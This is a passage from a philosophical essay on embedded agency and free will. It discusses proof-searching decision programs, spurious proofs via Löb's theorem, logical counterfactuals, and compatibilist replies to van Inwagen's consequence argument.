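2. That is the largest amount the agent has found, so it returns 2.
3. With that answer, world() pays $1,000, as anyone can check by running it.
4. The implication now has a true "if" part and a false "then" part, so the agent has found a proof of something false.

If the agent's axioms and rules of proof lead only to truths, no such proof exists. For the same reason, the agent can't discover early in its search that it will not return 2. It could extend that proof by a few lines to show that returning 2 implies a trillion dollars, and it would then return 2. (The extended proof would have to fit within the length limit.)

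We can prove that agent() returns 1 by running the program and writing down every step. But this proof includes the entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search covers.

One commenter wondered why the agent couldn't use Slepnev's explanation to predict its own action. The explanation assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot complete the argument.

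Slepnev concludes that a deterministic program can have a complete description of itself and its world and still consider several actions. The statements in its list serve the same purpose as the robot's "reachable" marks. He admits that the program is completely impractical, since it would have to go through an enormous number of proofs. It also suits only worlds where nothing about the agent matters except its answer. If world() could examine the code of agent(), it could penalise any particular program, so no agent would do well in every world.

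### Controlling a program that takes no inputs

It may seem odd to say that the agent influences what world() pays, because world() takes no inputs and its code already fixes the amount. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov argues against explaining this influence by treating the two places where world() runs agent() as hidden inputs that the agent fills in.

He imagines a version in which the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), that is written differently from agent() but always gives the same answer. If the agent looks only for places where its own code appears, it will find the final choice and miss the prediction. It will then treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed, and taking both boxes will again look $1,000 better. Slepnev's search avoids this mistake as long as it can prove that the two programs give the same answer, because it can then infer that if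 agent() returns 2, agent2() does too, and the opaque box is empty.

Nesov concludes that the agent should work out from the code how the outcome depends on its action, without having to be told. It may find that its decision matters in places where its own program never runs.

He also explains how deciding can help an agent that cannot change any mathematical fact. The agent can make "agent()==1" true by returning 1, whereas usually we can only find out whether a statement is true. This lets it infer that world() pays $1,000,000, which it could not infer before. The outcome was always going to be $1,000,000, but only because the agent was always going to decide this way. Drescher made a similar point about the agent that cannot change its future but gets the fruit because it worked out what would happen.

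Nesov uses the term "moral argument" for a pair of implications that gives the agent a reason to act, such as the two about the boxes. One of them has a false "if" part, but the agent can't tell which while it is choosing. It also won't normally find two different payoffs for the same action, since finding them would prove that it won't take that action. So each action seems to lead to a consistent possible world, although only one is consistent.

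### Five dollars or ten

Slepnev's agent is safe because it looks at all the proofs before choosing the largest amount. Small changes to this design can have terrible results. Benja Fallenstein noticed this before anyone else, according to the forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories that grew up alongside these programs.)

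*Embedded Agency* gives a simple example. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The agent's program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking $5 yields x, and taking $10 yields y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though it seems impossible to prove that taking the $5 yields more.

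The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if it has a proof of some statement P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. So the system can prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, since we would like to think that whatever a good system proves is true.

Let P be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes like this:

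1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it, if it searches for long enough. According to P, taking $5 yields more than taking $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false "if" part and is true too.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
6. All this follows from the code of the agent and its world, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It can prove that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
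7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is valid and P is true, but P is true only because the agent acted on it. Researchers call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer does not help the agent, since it has made no logical mistake to discover. Someone with a false belief about the left path could correct it by walking there, but this agent can't test its belief about the $10 in the same way, because the belief keeps it from ever taking the $10.

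*Embedded Agency* compares this with a person who knows she will take the $10. When asked what would happen if she took the $5, she may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind!" The answer is harmless because she still sees that taking the $5 is worse. The program has an equally absurd belief, but about the better option.

The example is slightly unfair, because the agent takes the $10 only if it fails to find a proof. It could instead look for the shortest proof about both payoffs and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. In this simple world, it would take the $10. But suppose the world program has to run a very long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof has to go through that calculation, whereas a spurious proof can skip it, because the agent will never take the action that triggers it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points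 out that the spurious proof can be much shorter as a result. If the calculation ended with the agent getting nothing instead of $10, the same spurious proof would lead it to the right choice for the wrong reason.

The post also describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and checks that it is valid before acting on it. The other program can still make the agent take the worse action by giving it a spurious proof.

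The kind of self-fulfilling proof that cost the agent $5 can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) is about a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If a proof that both cooperate exists, each will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, so they both cooperate.

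The difficulty also arises outside programs that search for proofs. Standard logics of knowledge include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent if the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, because an argument like Löb's then lets it derive any statement. Standard logics of belief have a similar problem. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid these problems.

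### Doing what one has proved one will not do

One repair is to start the agent's program with a rule that if the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. This is known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other to see who will swerve. The agent then resembles the machine that read a prediction on a screen and did the opposite, except that the prediction is now the agent's own.

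If the proof system proves only truths, the agent will never have to use the rule, because using it would make a proven statement false. The rule is still useful because it breaks the argument for the spurious proof at step 2. The agent might find a proof of P and still take the $10, because it had first found a proof that it would not take the $10. To exclude this, the system would have to prove that it contains no such proof. But a consistent system can't prove that any statement is unprovable, since this would amount to proving its own consistency. The system therefore can't prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

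One commenter on a forum version of the survey, *Decision Theory* by Demski and Garrabrant (2018), found the rule baffling. He argued that an agent that examines its code and sees that it will take the $10 should stop there, because anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov asked what the agent should do if it saw that it would take the $5. It could still take the $10, and then the examination could not really have given that answer. But the agent doesn't know in advance which answers are possible, so it has to be ready for all of them. The commenter replied that such an agent just needs a more accurate way to analyse its code. That would not have helped the agent that took the $5, because its proof was already accurate.

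The chicken rule requires an agent to be willing to do anything it proves it won't do, however terrible, so a single mistake in the agent's axioms could be disastrous. The rule also works less well for realistic programs, which don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they have proved. Garrabrant points out that a program might never prove "I take $5" but still prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". Proving this would not trigger the rule, but the program could use the statement to complete a spurious proof.

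Ignoring any proof about what it will do may not solve the agent's problem. In Garrabrant's example, the agent has a twin with exactly the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent may still be able to prove that its twin will take the $5, which gives it a reason to take the $5 as well.

Sometimes the chicken rule itself leads to a bad proof. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses only because its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if it had also proved that it would not cross, which would trigger the chicken rule. In that case its proof system would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's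 theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge.

### Leaving some uncertainty

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. The probability of a flood, given that the robot goes left, is the probability that it goes left *and* there is a flood, divided by the probability that it goes left. If the robot is certain that it won't go left, this is 0/0, which is undefined. This gives a mathematical reason for the weak thesis that an agent who is choosing should not give any of her options a probability of 0.

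*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole universe, including the agent, so its own action is evidence about which universe it is in and how similar agents will behave. To avoid dividing by zero when the agent considers an action it is certain not to take, the theory requires a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every possible course of events some probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random.

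This guarantees that the calculation has an answer, but not that the answer is sensible. Suppose the robot at the fork has only two hypotheses. It is 99% confident in a universe where the map is correct and it always goes right. It gives the remaining 1% to a universe where everything is random and it goes left half the time. On the supposition that it goes left, the probability of the random universe is

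(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 1.

The robot would expect going left to have completely random results, even though it has an excellent map of the left path. It would do better with more hypotheses, including some in which it goes left and the map is still correct. But the grain of uncertainty doesn't ensure that these hypotheses have enough weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's predictions become accurate for the events that actually happen, but this result doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

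*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster. If that is why it goes left, its reasoning is faulty, because the damage would come from the cosmic ray rather than the path.

A more promising idea is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it can learn from experience what happens. The agent must be unable to predict when it is about to do this, or it may treat what it learns as applying only to those occasions. Even then, a rare random action can fail to show what would happen if the agent took that action regularly. Suppose someone is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant steals at random on one rare occasion, the interviewer may not see it coming, and stealing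 may turn out well. But if the applicant steals habitually, the interviewer will notice and won't hire her. Garrabrant adds that some experiments are irreversible, such as an agent shutting itself off.

An agent that never experiments may have no information about its alternatives, even if it can predict its own future perfectly. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment, which makes predictions for any series of actions, from a model of the agent and environment as they actually run together. The combined model makes no prediction for an action that the agent never takes in a given situation. Instead, it outputs a special failure symbol and stays in a "sink", where it gives no further predictions. For an agent that follows a deterministic rule, every action except one leads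 to the sink.

In one example, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. An agent can either hold the state fixed or reset it at random, and it gets a noisy reading each time. A full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, because an agent that kept holding could collect more and more evidence about the hidden value. But this agent never holds more than twice before resetting, so a model restricted to what it actually does needs only six states, including the sink. The smaller model covers everything that will happen to the agent, but it can't predict what would happen if the agent held ten times in a row. To have that option in any useful sense, the agent needs to know more about the environment than it will learn from its own behaviour.

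### What would the rejected action have led to?

Even when Slepnev's agent works perfectly, the implication for the action it rejects is hard to interpret. Fallenstein raised this problem in a comment on Slepnev's post. Suppose the agent finds proofs that returning 1 implies a payoff of 5 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. It returns 2 and gets 1,000, as expected, but this doesn't show that it *would* have got 5 if it had returned 1. Fallenstein thought that claim had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search had found a certain proof.

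Fallenstein also described a world in which the agent gets 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose an adviser tells the agent that returning 1 almost certainly implies a payoff of 1, and that returning 2 almost certainly implies a payoff of 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both implications are true. The first is misleading, but it counts as true because its "if" part, that the agent returns 1, is false. We therefore couldn't catch a bad adviser just by checking whether its statements turn out to be true.

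Before Slepnev's agent chooses, it can find a proof that taking both boxes implies getting $1,000, but it can't find one that taking both implies getting a trillion. Once it has chosen and has time for longer proofs, it can prove that it was never going to take both, and both implications follow from that. Slepnev's model therefore gives a meaning to "I could take both boxes" before the choice, but it doesn't explain why "I would have had $1,000" describes the rejected action better afterwards than "I would have had a trillion".

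One response is to look for a general theory of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some logical counterfactuals seem reasonable. One example is that if P equalled NP, which would roughly mean that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. They think this would still seem right even after someone had proved that P and NP are different. Computer scientists also ask what else they could solve if they could solve the halting problem, which no program can solve, and this question has right and wrong answers.

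The standard philosophical theory of counterfactuals makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On the standard theory, it is true that people would have been surprised if he had succeeded, but it is also true that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. Some philosophers accept this result, a position called vacuism. Huang and Wen reject it and propose a logic that includes impossible worlds, so that these counterfactuals can be false.

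Their logic separates worlds that break the laws of logic from those that only violate the nature of things. We can then suppose that gold had atomic number 50, which they regard as impossible, and still reason normally about whether it would be a metal. But the logic relies on a function that selects the relevant worlds for each "if" part, and it doesn't specify how to select them. The agent needs this information to know whether to consider an impossible world in which taking both boxes pays $1,000 or one in which it pays a trillion.

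Soares and Fallenstein tried to answer this question with a diagram that has a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, changing this node would change both the prediction and the choice. But they could not say how to draw such a diagram in general. It would have to show that two programs in different languages carry out the same algorithm. It would also have to cover an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, and programs that resemble the agent's without referring to it.

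Their other attempt is a proof search much like Slepnev's. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that provably leads to one of them. It works when a program uses it to make its own choice, but it can fail when we use it to judge another program. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, which lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code is just "return Low". We can prove that it never returns Med, so we can also prove that returning Med implies a payoff of 3. If the search checks Med before High, it will wrongly pick Med as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein admit that a satisfactory general theory may not exist.

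Jessica Taylor, who has worked on this problem, doubts that there could be a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, because anyone who reasons about a contradictory world for long enough will run into the contradiction. She describes two ways to do without them.

The simpler answer is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent is uncertain what it will do and can use implications to choose. Afterwards it knows what it did, and the implications about the actions it rejected are trivially true. This view fits Slepnev's program well, but it does not remove spurious proofs. It also makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well, because the two may be uncertain about different things.

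Taylor came to prefer the view that an agent would have had different code if it had acted differently. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A, goes right, and later confirms that A always outputs "go right" in that situation. Taylor says that if the robot had gone left, its code would have been different, such as B, and it would have seen B when it looked. On this view, it is a mistake for the robot to imagine going left while still having code A. But the view also implies that what the robot saw before it acted depends on what it goes on to do, which conflicts with the usual view that causes come before their effects.

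An outsider can make a similar comparison in Newcomb's problem by replacing agent() with a program that returns 2. If she replaces it in both places, world() pays $1,000, and there is no way to get a trillion. This gives a clear answer, although strictly speaking about a different program. The comparison is easy only because she already knows which part of the world is the agent, and *Embedded Agency* points out that dividing up the world this way is most of the work.

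A critic of Taylor's view objected that different code might come with many other differences. Suppose a robot has learned over many trials that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A robot that would still go right after those trials might have been built in a very different world, where going right probably yields 100. If our robot imagines that world when it considers going right, it may go right and get 5. Taylor replied that if a program always picks the best option, it is even harder to imagine that program picking the worse one, so it makes more sense to suppose that the robot has a different program. Even if so, a useful answer must also keep the rewards the same, and Taylor acknowledges that she has not yet worked out a theory that does this.

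## If only one future is possible, can "I could have done otherwise" be true?

Jessica Taylor thinks a robot that went right would have had different code if it had gone left. Something similar holds for people if determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature then entail that the walker goes right at the fork, so if she had gone left, the past or the laws would have been different. Peter van Inwagen argued that she therefore could not have gone left, because nobody has any power over the past or the laws.

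### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's best-known version of the argument, from 1983, uses the letter N. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the two rules it relies on:

- **Rule alpha:** from □p, infer Np. The box means "necessarily", so the rule is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
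- **Rule beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. Suppose nobody has any choice about whether it rained in the hills last night, or about whether the river is high if it did. Then nobody has any choice about whether the river is high.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L all the laws of nature, and R the statement that the walker goes right. The argument goes like this:

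1. □((P₀ & L) → R). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → R)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(P₀ → (L → R)). This follows from step 2 by rule alpha.
4. NP₀. Nobody has any choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → R). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by rule beta.
6. NL. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
7. NR. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by rule beta.

So the walker had no choice about going right. Since R could be any truth, nobody ever has a choice about anything if determinism is true.

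Some philosophers who accept the argument conclude that determinism is false, and others conclude that nobody is free to do otherwise. According to *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025), traditional compatibilists reject either step 4 or step 6. Those who reject step 4 say that the walker may have been able to go left even though the past would have been different if she had. Those who reject step 6 say the same about the laws. Neither group thinks that anyone can change the past or suspend a law.

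Rule beta also faces a counterexample. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson pointed out that the two rules together allow us to infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. They then described someone who doesn't toss her coin. The coin doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails, and she has no choice about either fact, because she can't control which side a coin lands on. But she does have a choice about whether it lands neither way, since she could have tossed it. Rule alpha seems valid, so rule beta must be invalid.

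Van Inwagen responded by changing what N means. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. The coin is no longer a problem, because it might have landed heads if its owner had tossed it. The truth that it didn't land heads is therefore not untouchable.

Hausmann argues that the repaired rule beta follows from the standard logic of counterfactuals. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler version that combines ideas from David Widerker, Michael Huemer and Alexander Pruss. If p would still be true whatever anyone did, and p guarantees q, then q would still be true whatever anyone did. Substituting "P₀ & L" for p and R for q gives van Inwagen's conclusion in one step.

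The logic of this version is hard to fault, but the argument depends heavily on one premise, that the past and the laws would both have been exactly as they are even if people had done other things they were able to do. If determinism is true, going left is inconsistent with the actual past and laws taken together, so anyone who thinks the walker was able to go left will reject the premise. The argument can persuade only someone who finds the premise more obvious than the claim that she could have gone left.

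### "I would have, if I had chosen to"

G. E. Moore proposed in *Ethics* (1912) that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to". A statement like this is compatible with determinism. Even if it was certain all along that the walker would choose the right-hand path, it can still be true that she would have gone left if she had chosen to, because the left-hand path was clear.

Austin replied to Moore in *Ifs and Cans*. He first noted that the "if" in "I can if I choose" differs from the "if" in an ordinary conditional. "I pant if I run" implies that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it doesn't imply that I pant. "I can if I choose" doesn't imply that if I can't, I don't choose to, but it does imply that I can, whether or not I choose to, just as "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" implies that there are biscuits.

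His more damaging point concerns a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions he faced, not that he would have holed it in different ones. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. So "I could have" can be true when "I would have, if I had tried" is false.

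The reverse can also happen. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles (2025) describes someone whom a hypnotist has manipulated into not wanting to go for a walk. It may still be true that she would go if she wanted to, since nothing is wrong with her legs and the door is open. But she isn't free to go, because she isn't free to want to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) makes the same objection with an agent whose obsession is so deep that she can only try to do one thing. Yudkowsky's man at the edge of the cliff may be another example.

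Moore's defenders could add that the agent must also have been able to choose differently, but then they need to say what "able to choose" means. If it means that she would have chosen differently if she had chosen to choose differently, the hypnotist may have prevented that too. If it means something else, Moore has not explained every kind of "could" that matters here.

List also uses an argument from the philosopher Keith Lehrer to show that the two statements differ in meaning. Suppose that the hypnotised woman doesn't try to go for a walk, and that if she doesn't try, she can't go. It follows that she can't go, but not that she would fail if she tried. Since these premises contradict one statement but not the other, the two can't mean the same thing.

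### Abilities as dispositions

More recent compatibilists, including Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and even if it is packed so well that it wouldn't break if dropped. On Fara's account, roughly, an agent is able to do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries in suitable circumstances.

Treating abilities as dispositions explains how Austin's golfer could have holed the short putt he missed. He is disposed to hole short putts when he tries, even though he misses some, just as a fragile glass sometimes survives a knock. This view also fits easily with determinism, because a glass in a deterministic world is still fragile even if it was always going to stay safely in a cupboard.

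As it stands, the account fails in the hypnosis case. The woman is still disposed to walk when she tries to, because the hypnotist interfered only with whether she would try. But Vihvelin thinks free will also involves dispositions to choose in response to reasons, so she could answer that the hypnotist may have taken one of these away.

But the woman may still have the disposition to respond to reasons for walking during the trance, since she will respond to them as soon as it ends. The trance would then be like the packing around the glass, and according to the theory, she would have an ability that she can't use. List raises this difficulty with the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. Like the tennis player without a racquet, the pianist lacks the specific ability, which is the kind the walker claims at the flood.

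A defender could require that nothing stop the disposition from showing itself on the occasion. David Lewis, a leading critic of van Inwagen's argument, was working on such an account before he died in 2001. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss an outline found among his papers in *Nihil Obstat*. According to the outline, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer" of the action. A locked gate would presumably qualify. An incompatibilist will say that the remote past and the laws of nature qualify too, so we still need to know how they are related to the path the walker didn't take.

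### Being able to break a law

In a deterministic world, if the walker had gone left, something else would have been different too. Lewis thought the past would have been the same until shortly before she chose. Then a small "miracle" would have occurred, an event that breaks the actual laws of nature, such as a few extra neurons firing in her brain. After that, everything would have followed the laws again.

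This makes it sound as if anyone who could have acted otherwise could have broken a law of nature. In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis answered by distinguishing two claims:

- **Weak:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- **Strong:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, her act would itself have broken a law, or would have caused an event that broke one.

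Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law in the strong sense. Lewis thought nobody can do this. The walker needs only the weak ability. Walking down the left path would not itself break any law of nature, and the miracle in her brain would have happened before she set off, so her walking would not have caused it.

To keep the two claims distinct, Lewis has to deny a principle that Pruss (2010) states in *Lewis on what we can do*: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. There are good reasons to deny it. Suppose the walker can cross a bridge. If she crossed it, the bridge would be standing at the time, but it doesn't follow that she can make the bridge stand.

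Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will* that the part of the consequence argument Lewis rejects depends on the sense of ability we use. In the weak sense, the walker had a choice about the laws, so step 6 is false. In the strong sense, step 6 is true, but rule beta fails. Nothing she was able to do would have broken a law or altered the past, yet she was able to go left.

Van Inwagen still maintained that acting freely in a deterministic world would require an ability to perform miracles. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee disagrees, but she also thinks that Lewis can't rule out that people have this ability, given his view of laws. For Lewis, the laws are the best summary of everything that happens, not something that forces events to happen, so it isn't clear why they should limit anyone's abilities. Beebee argues that a broadly conditional account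 of abilities would solve this problem. It could say that people can't throw stones faster than light because they would fail if they tried. Moore's "if" is therefore still useful, even if it can't explain "could" alone.

### The raised hand

Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr, think that if the walker had gone left, the laws would have held without exception and the past would have been slightly different instead. The differences might be microscopic, but they would go back to the beginning of the universe.

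An example from Drescher makes this sound less strange. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the state of the universe a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand, and if he would prefer it to have lacked P, he can keep his hand down.

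Drescher claims that he has exactly as much choice about whether that past state had P as he has about raising his hand, though he doesn't claim to change or cause the past. If he cared about P but kept his hand down because the past can't be changed, he would be making the fatalist's mistake and would needlessly miss out on what he wanted.

Determinism makes Drescher's example more interesting than an ordinary case of making a statement about the past true. Someone who buys the last ticket for a concert today makes it true that yesterday was the day before it sold out, which is unremarkable. P is also partly about the future, but if the laws are fixed, a state that leads to a raised hand must differ from one that doesn't in where its particles are. So if he had kept his hand down, some particles would have been somewhere else a billion years ago. He could not use this to arrange the past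 to suit himself in any other way, because he doesn't know which arrangements of particles lead to a raised hand.

Lewis and Drescher both distinguish between what would be true if an agent acted and what her action would cause. But Drescher lets the past vary, while Lewis keeps nearly all of it fixed and lets the laws vary. Drescher also accepts that people have "a choice about" things they don't cause, which van Inwagen denies in step 4 of his argument.

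### Neither the laws nor the distant past

Many people will find both answers hard to believe. It seems obvious that if the walker had gone left, the laws of physics would still have held and the early universe would have been the same. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow (2021) tries to show that both claims are true.

One reason to want this comes from a pair of betting problems that Gallow adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In one of them, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. You must choose one of these bets:

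| | No law is ever violated | A law is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Obviously you should take bet a. But causal decision theory tells you to choose by comparing what *would* happen if you took each bet, and Lewis's account then gives terrible advice:

1. Suppose you are in fact going to take bet a, which will pay $10. If you had taken bet b, there would have been a miracle, so bet b would have paid $11.
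2. Suppose you are in fact going to take bet b, which will pay $1. If you had taken bet a, there would have been a miracle, so bet a would have paid nothing.
3. Either way, bet b does better than the alternative. So the theory recommends bet b, although you are certain that it will pay only $1.

The other problem involves a difference in the universe's initial conditions instead of a miracle, and it causes the same trouble for Dorr's account.

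In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses similar bets and blames the decision theory. He thinks you should judge each option on the assumption that it is consistent with all the facts your choice doesn't affect. If bet b is consistent with the actual past and laws, taking it involves no miracle and pays $1. Bet a is therefore better.

Gallow changes the theory of counterfactuals instead. To find out what would have happened if you had chosen differently, you list the relevant factors and work out which influence which. You then change your choice, keep everything it doesn't influence, and recalculate the rest. This is much like McCarthy and Hayes's method of cutting a machine's output wire and sending a different signal. Your choice doesn't influence whether a law is violated, so that stays the same when you switch to bet b, and you get $1. Initial conditions stay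 the same for the same reason.

Lewis might object that your choice does influence whether there is a miracle, since there is one in every nearby possibility where you take bet b. Gallow replies that we also need to consider slightly different ways you might have taken bet a, such as reaching for it a moment later. If Lewis is right, those possibilities contain miracles too. So whether there is a miracle doesn't depend on which bet you take.

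This view requires Gallow to give up a principle that normally holds: if two things would each have been true, then anything that follows from them together would also have been true. The actual laws and initial conditions together entail that you take bet a, so we can't say that if you had taken bet b, the laws *and* the initial conditions would both have been the same. Gallow cannot test this combined claim in a single model, because the factors in a model have to be able to vary independently, and here the laws and the initial conditions settle the choice.

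If Gallow is right, steps 4 and 6 of the consequence argument can both be true, because neither the past nor the laws would have been different if the walker had gone left. The argument would instead fail at rule beta, which would be invalid even after van Inwagen's repair, since Hausmann's defence of it relies on the kind of reasoning that Gallow rejects.

Schwarz raises eleven objections in a blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One is that two correct but partial descriptions of what influences what ought to fit together into a larger one, and Gallow's do not. Another is that Gallow's theory doesn't cover some combined bets. According to Gallow, you should accept a bet that the laws hold and a bet that the initial conditions are what you think they are. But the theory gives no recommendation about a single bet combining the two, because no model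 includes both. It is hard to see why combining two good bets should make such a difference. Giving up a basic rule of reasoning to save two intuitions may also not seem worthwhile, though Lewis and Dorr each have to give up one of those intuitions.

### Possible for an agent

The philosopher Christian List accepts that "could have done otherwise" means that it was possible to do otherwise, without any unstated condition. He argues that such a claim can be true in a deterministic world because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world.

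Physics describes a person facing a choice in terms of particles, while psychology describes her in terms of her beliefs, preferences and surroundings. The psychological description is coarser because many arrangements of particles can amount to the same belief, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. But two people can't differ in their beliefs without some physical difference between them or their surroundings. List calls a description at the coarser level an "agential state".

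Suppose there are only two physical states, s1 and s2, in which the walker is standing at the fork with a certain set of beliefs and preferences. Call this agential state A. The laws of physics lead from each physical state to exactly one later state:

| Physical state at the fork | Agential state at the fork | What the laws lead to |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | she goes left |
| s2 | A | she goes right |

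At the physical level, if the walker is in s2, she will go right, and the laws allow no other future from that state. But at the agential level, the same two histories are "A, then left" and "A, then right", which are identical up to the moment of choice and then diverge. On List's definition, an action is possible for an agent if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that moment *at the agential level*. So it was possible for the walker to go left, even though she was in s2.

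List thinks this is the right level because our best theories of human behaviour describe people as choosing among several options, and those theories are our best guide to what people are like. Similarly, we count unemployment as real even though it isn't a concept in quantum mechanics. He also thinks people ordinarily have this level in mind. When someone says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, she means that his capacities as an agent allowed it, not that the position of every particle in Rome did.

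He therefore thinks van Inwagen's argument confuses two levels, because it applies "nobody has a choice about" to statements of fundamental physics. *No Easy Compatibilism* answers that this is not a confusion, because someone who can put an electron into a particle collider by pressing a button has a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider.

List's account depends on psychology not being deterministic itself, and he accepts that people could not do otherwise if it were. This is awkward for the walker, who always takes the path she rates higher. If this is an exact law of her psychology, and A includes her ratings of 5 and 3, then A can lead only to her going right, and s1 does not exist. List thinks we are unlikely ever to discover exact laws like this, since people sometimes act against their own preferences. Even so, it would be odd if she lost the ability to go left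 just by becoming perfectly consistent. Knowles adds that psychologists would probably be delighted to discover exact laws of behaviour, whereas on List's view they would have undermined an assumption their explanations need.

### Ignorance under another name?

The most common objection to List is that his alternatives exist only because the agential description leaves things out. The walker was in s2, and anyone who knew this would know she was going to go right. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares her to someone playing a video game. The computer can store the current state of the game as either of two strings of code. One string always leads to outcome B and the other to a different outcome. The player thinks both outcomes are possible. If she found out which string the computer had stored, she would rightly conclude that she had never had a genuine alternative.

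In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that the objection only restates what he has already granted, that the world is deterministic at the physical level. Indeterminism at the agential level means that the agential state doesn't determine what happens next, and that remains true however much anyone knows about particles. He also points out that there may be no fundamental level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could consistently alternate between determinism and indeterminism. In such a world, it would make no sense to ask whether the future is *really* open.

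He also answers critics who suggest that decision theory needs only the options people imagine they have, by pointing out that decision theorists already distinguish these from the options people actually have. They use the term "consideration set" for the options someone has in mind, which may be only some of those available to her.

List is right that the branching in his model is not a matter of ignorance. Someone who knew the position of every particle would still agree that A can lead to either path. But this doesn't show that the walker had the *ability* to take either one. Suppose there is a gate on the left path, and s1 and s2 differ only in a hairline crack inside the latch, too small to appear in any theory of human behaviour. In s1 the gate opens when she pushes it, and in s2 it jams. If the actual state is s2, going through the gate is still possible for her by List's definition,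 even though it would stay shut however long she pushed.

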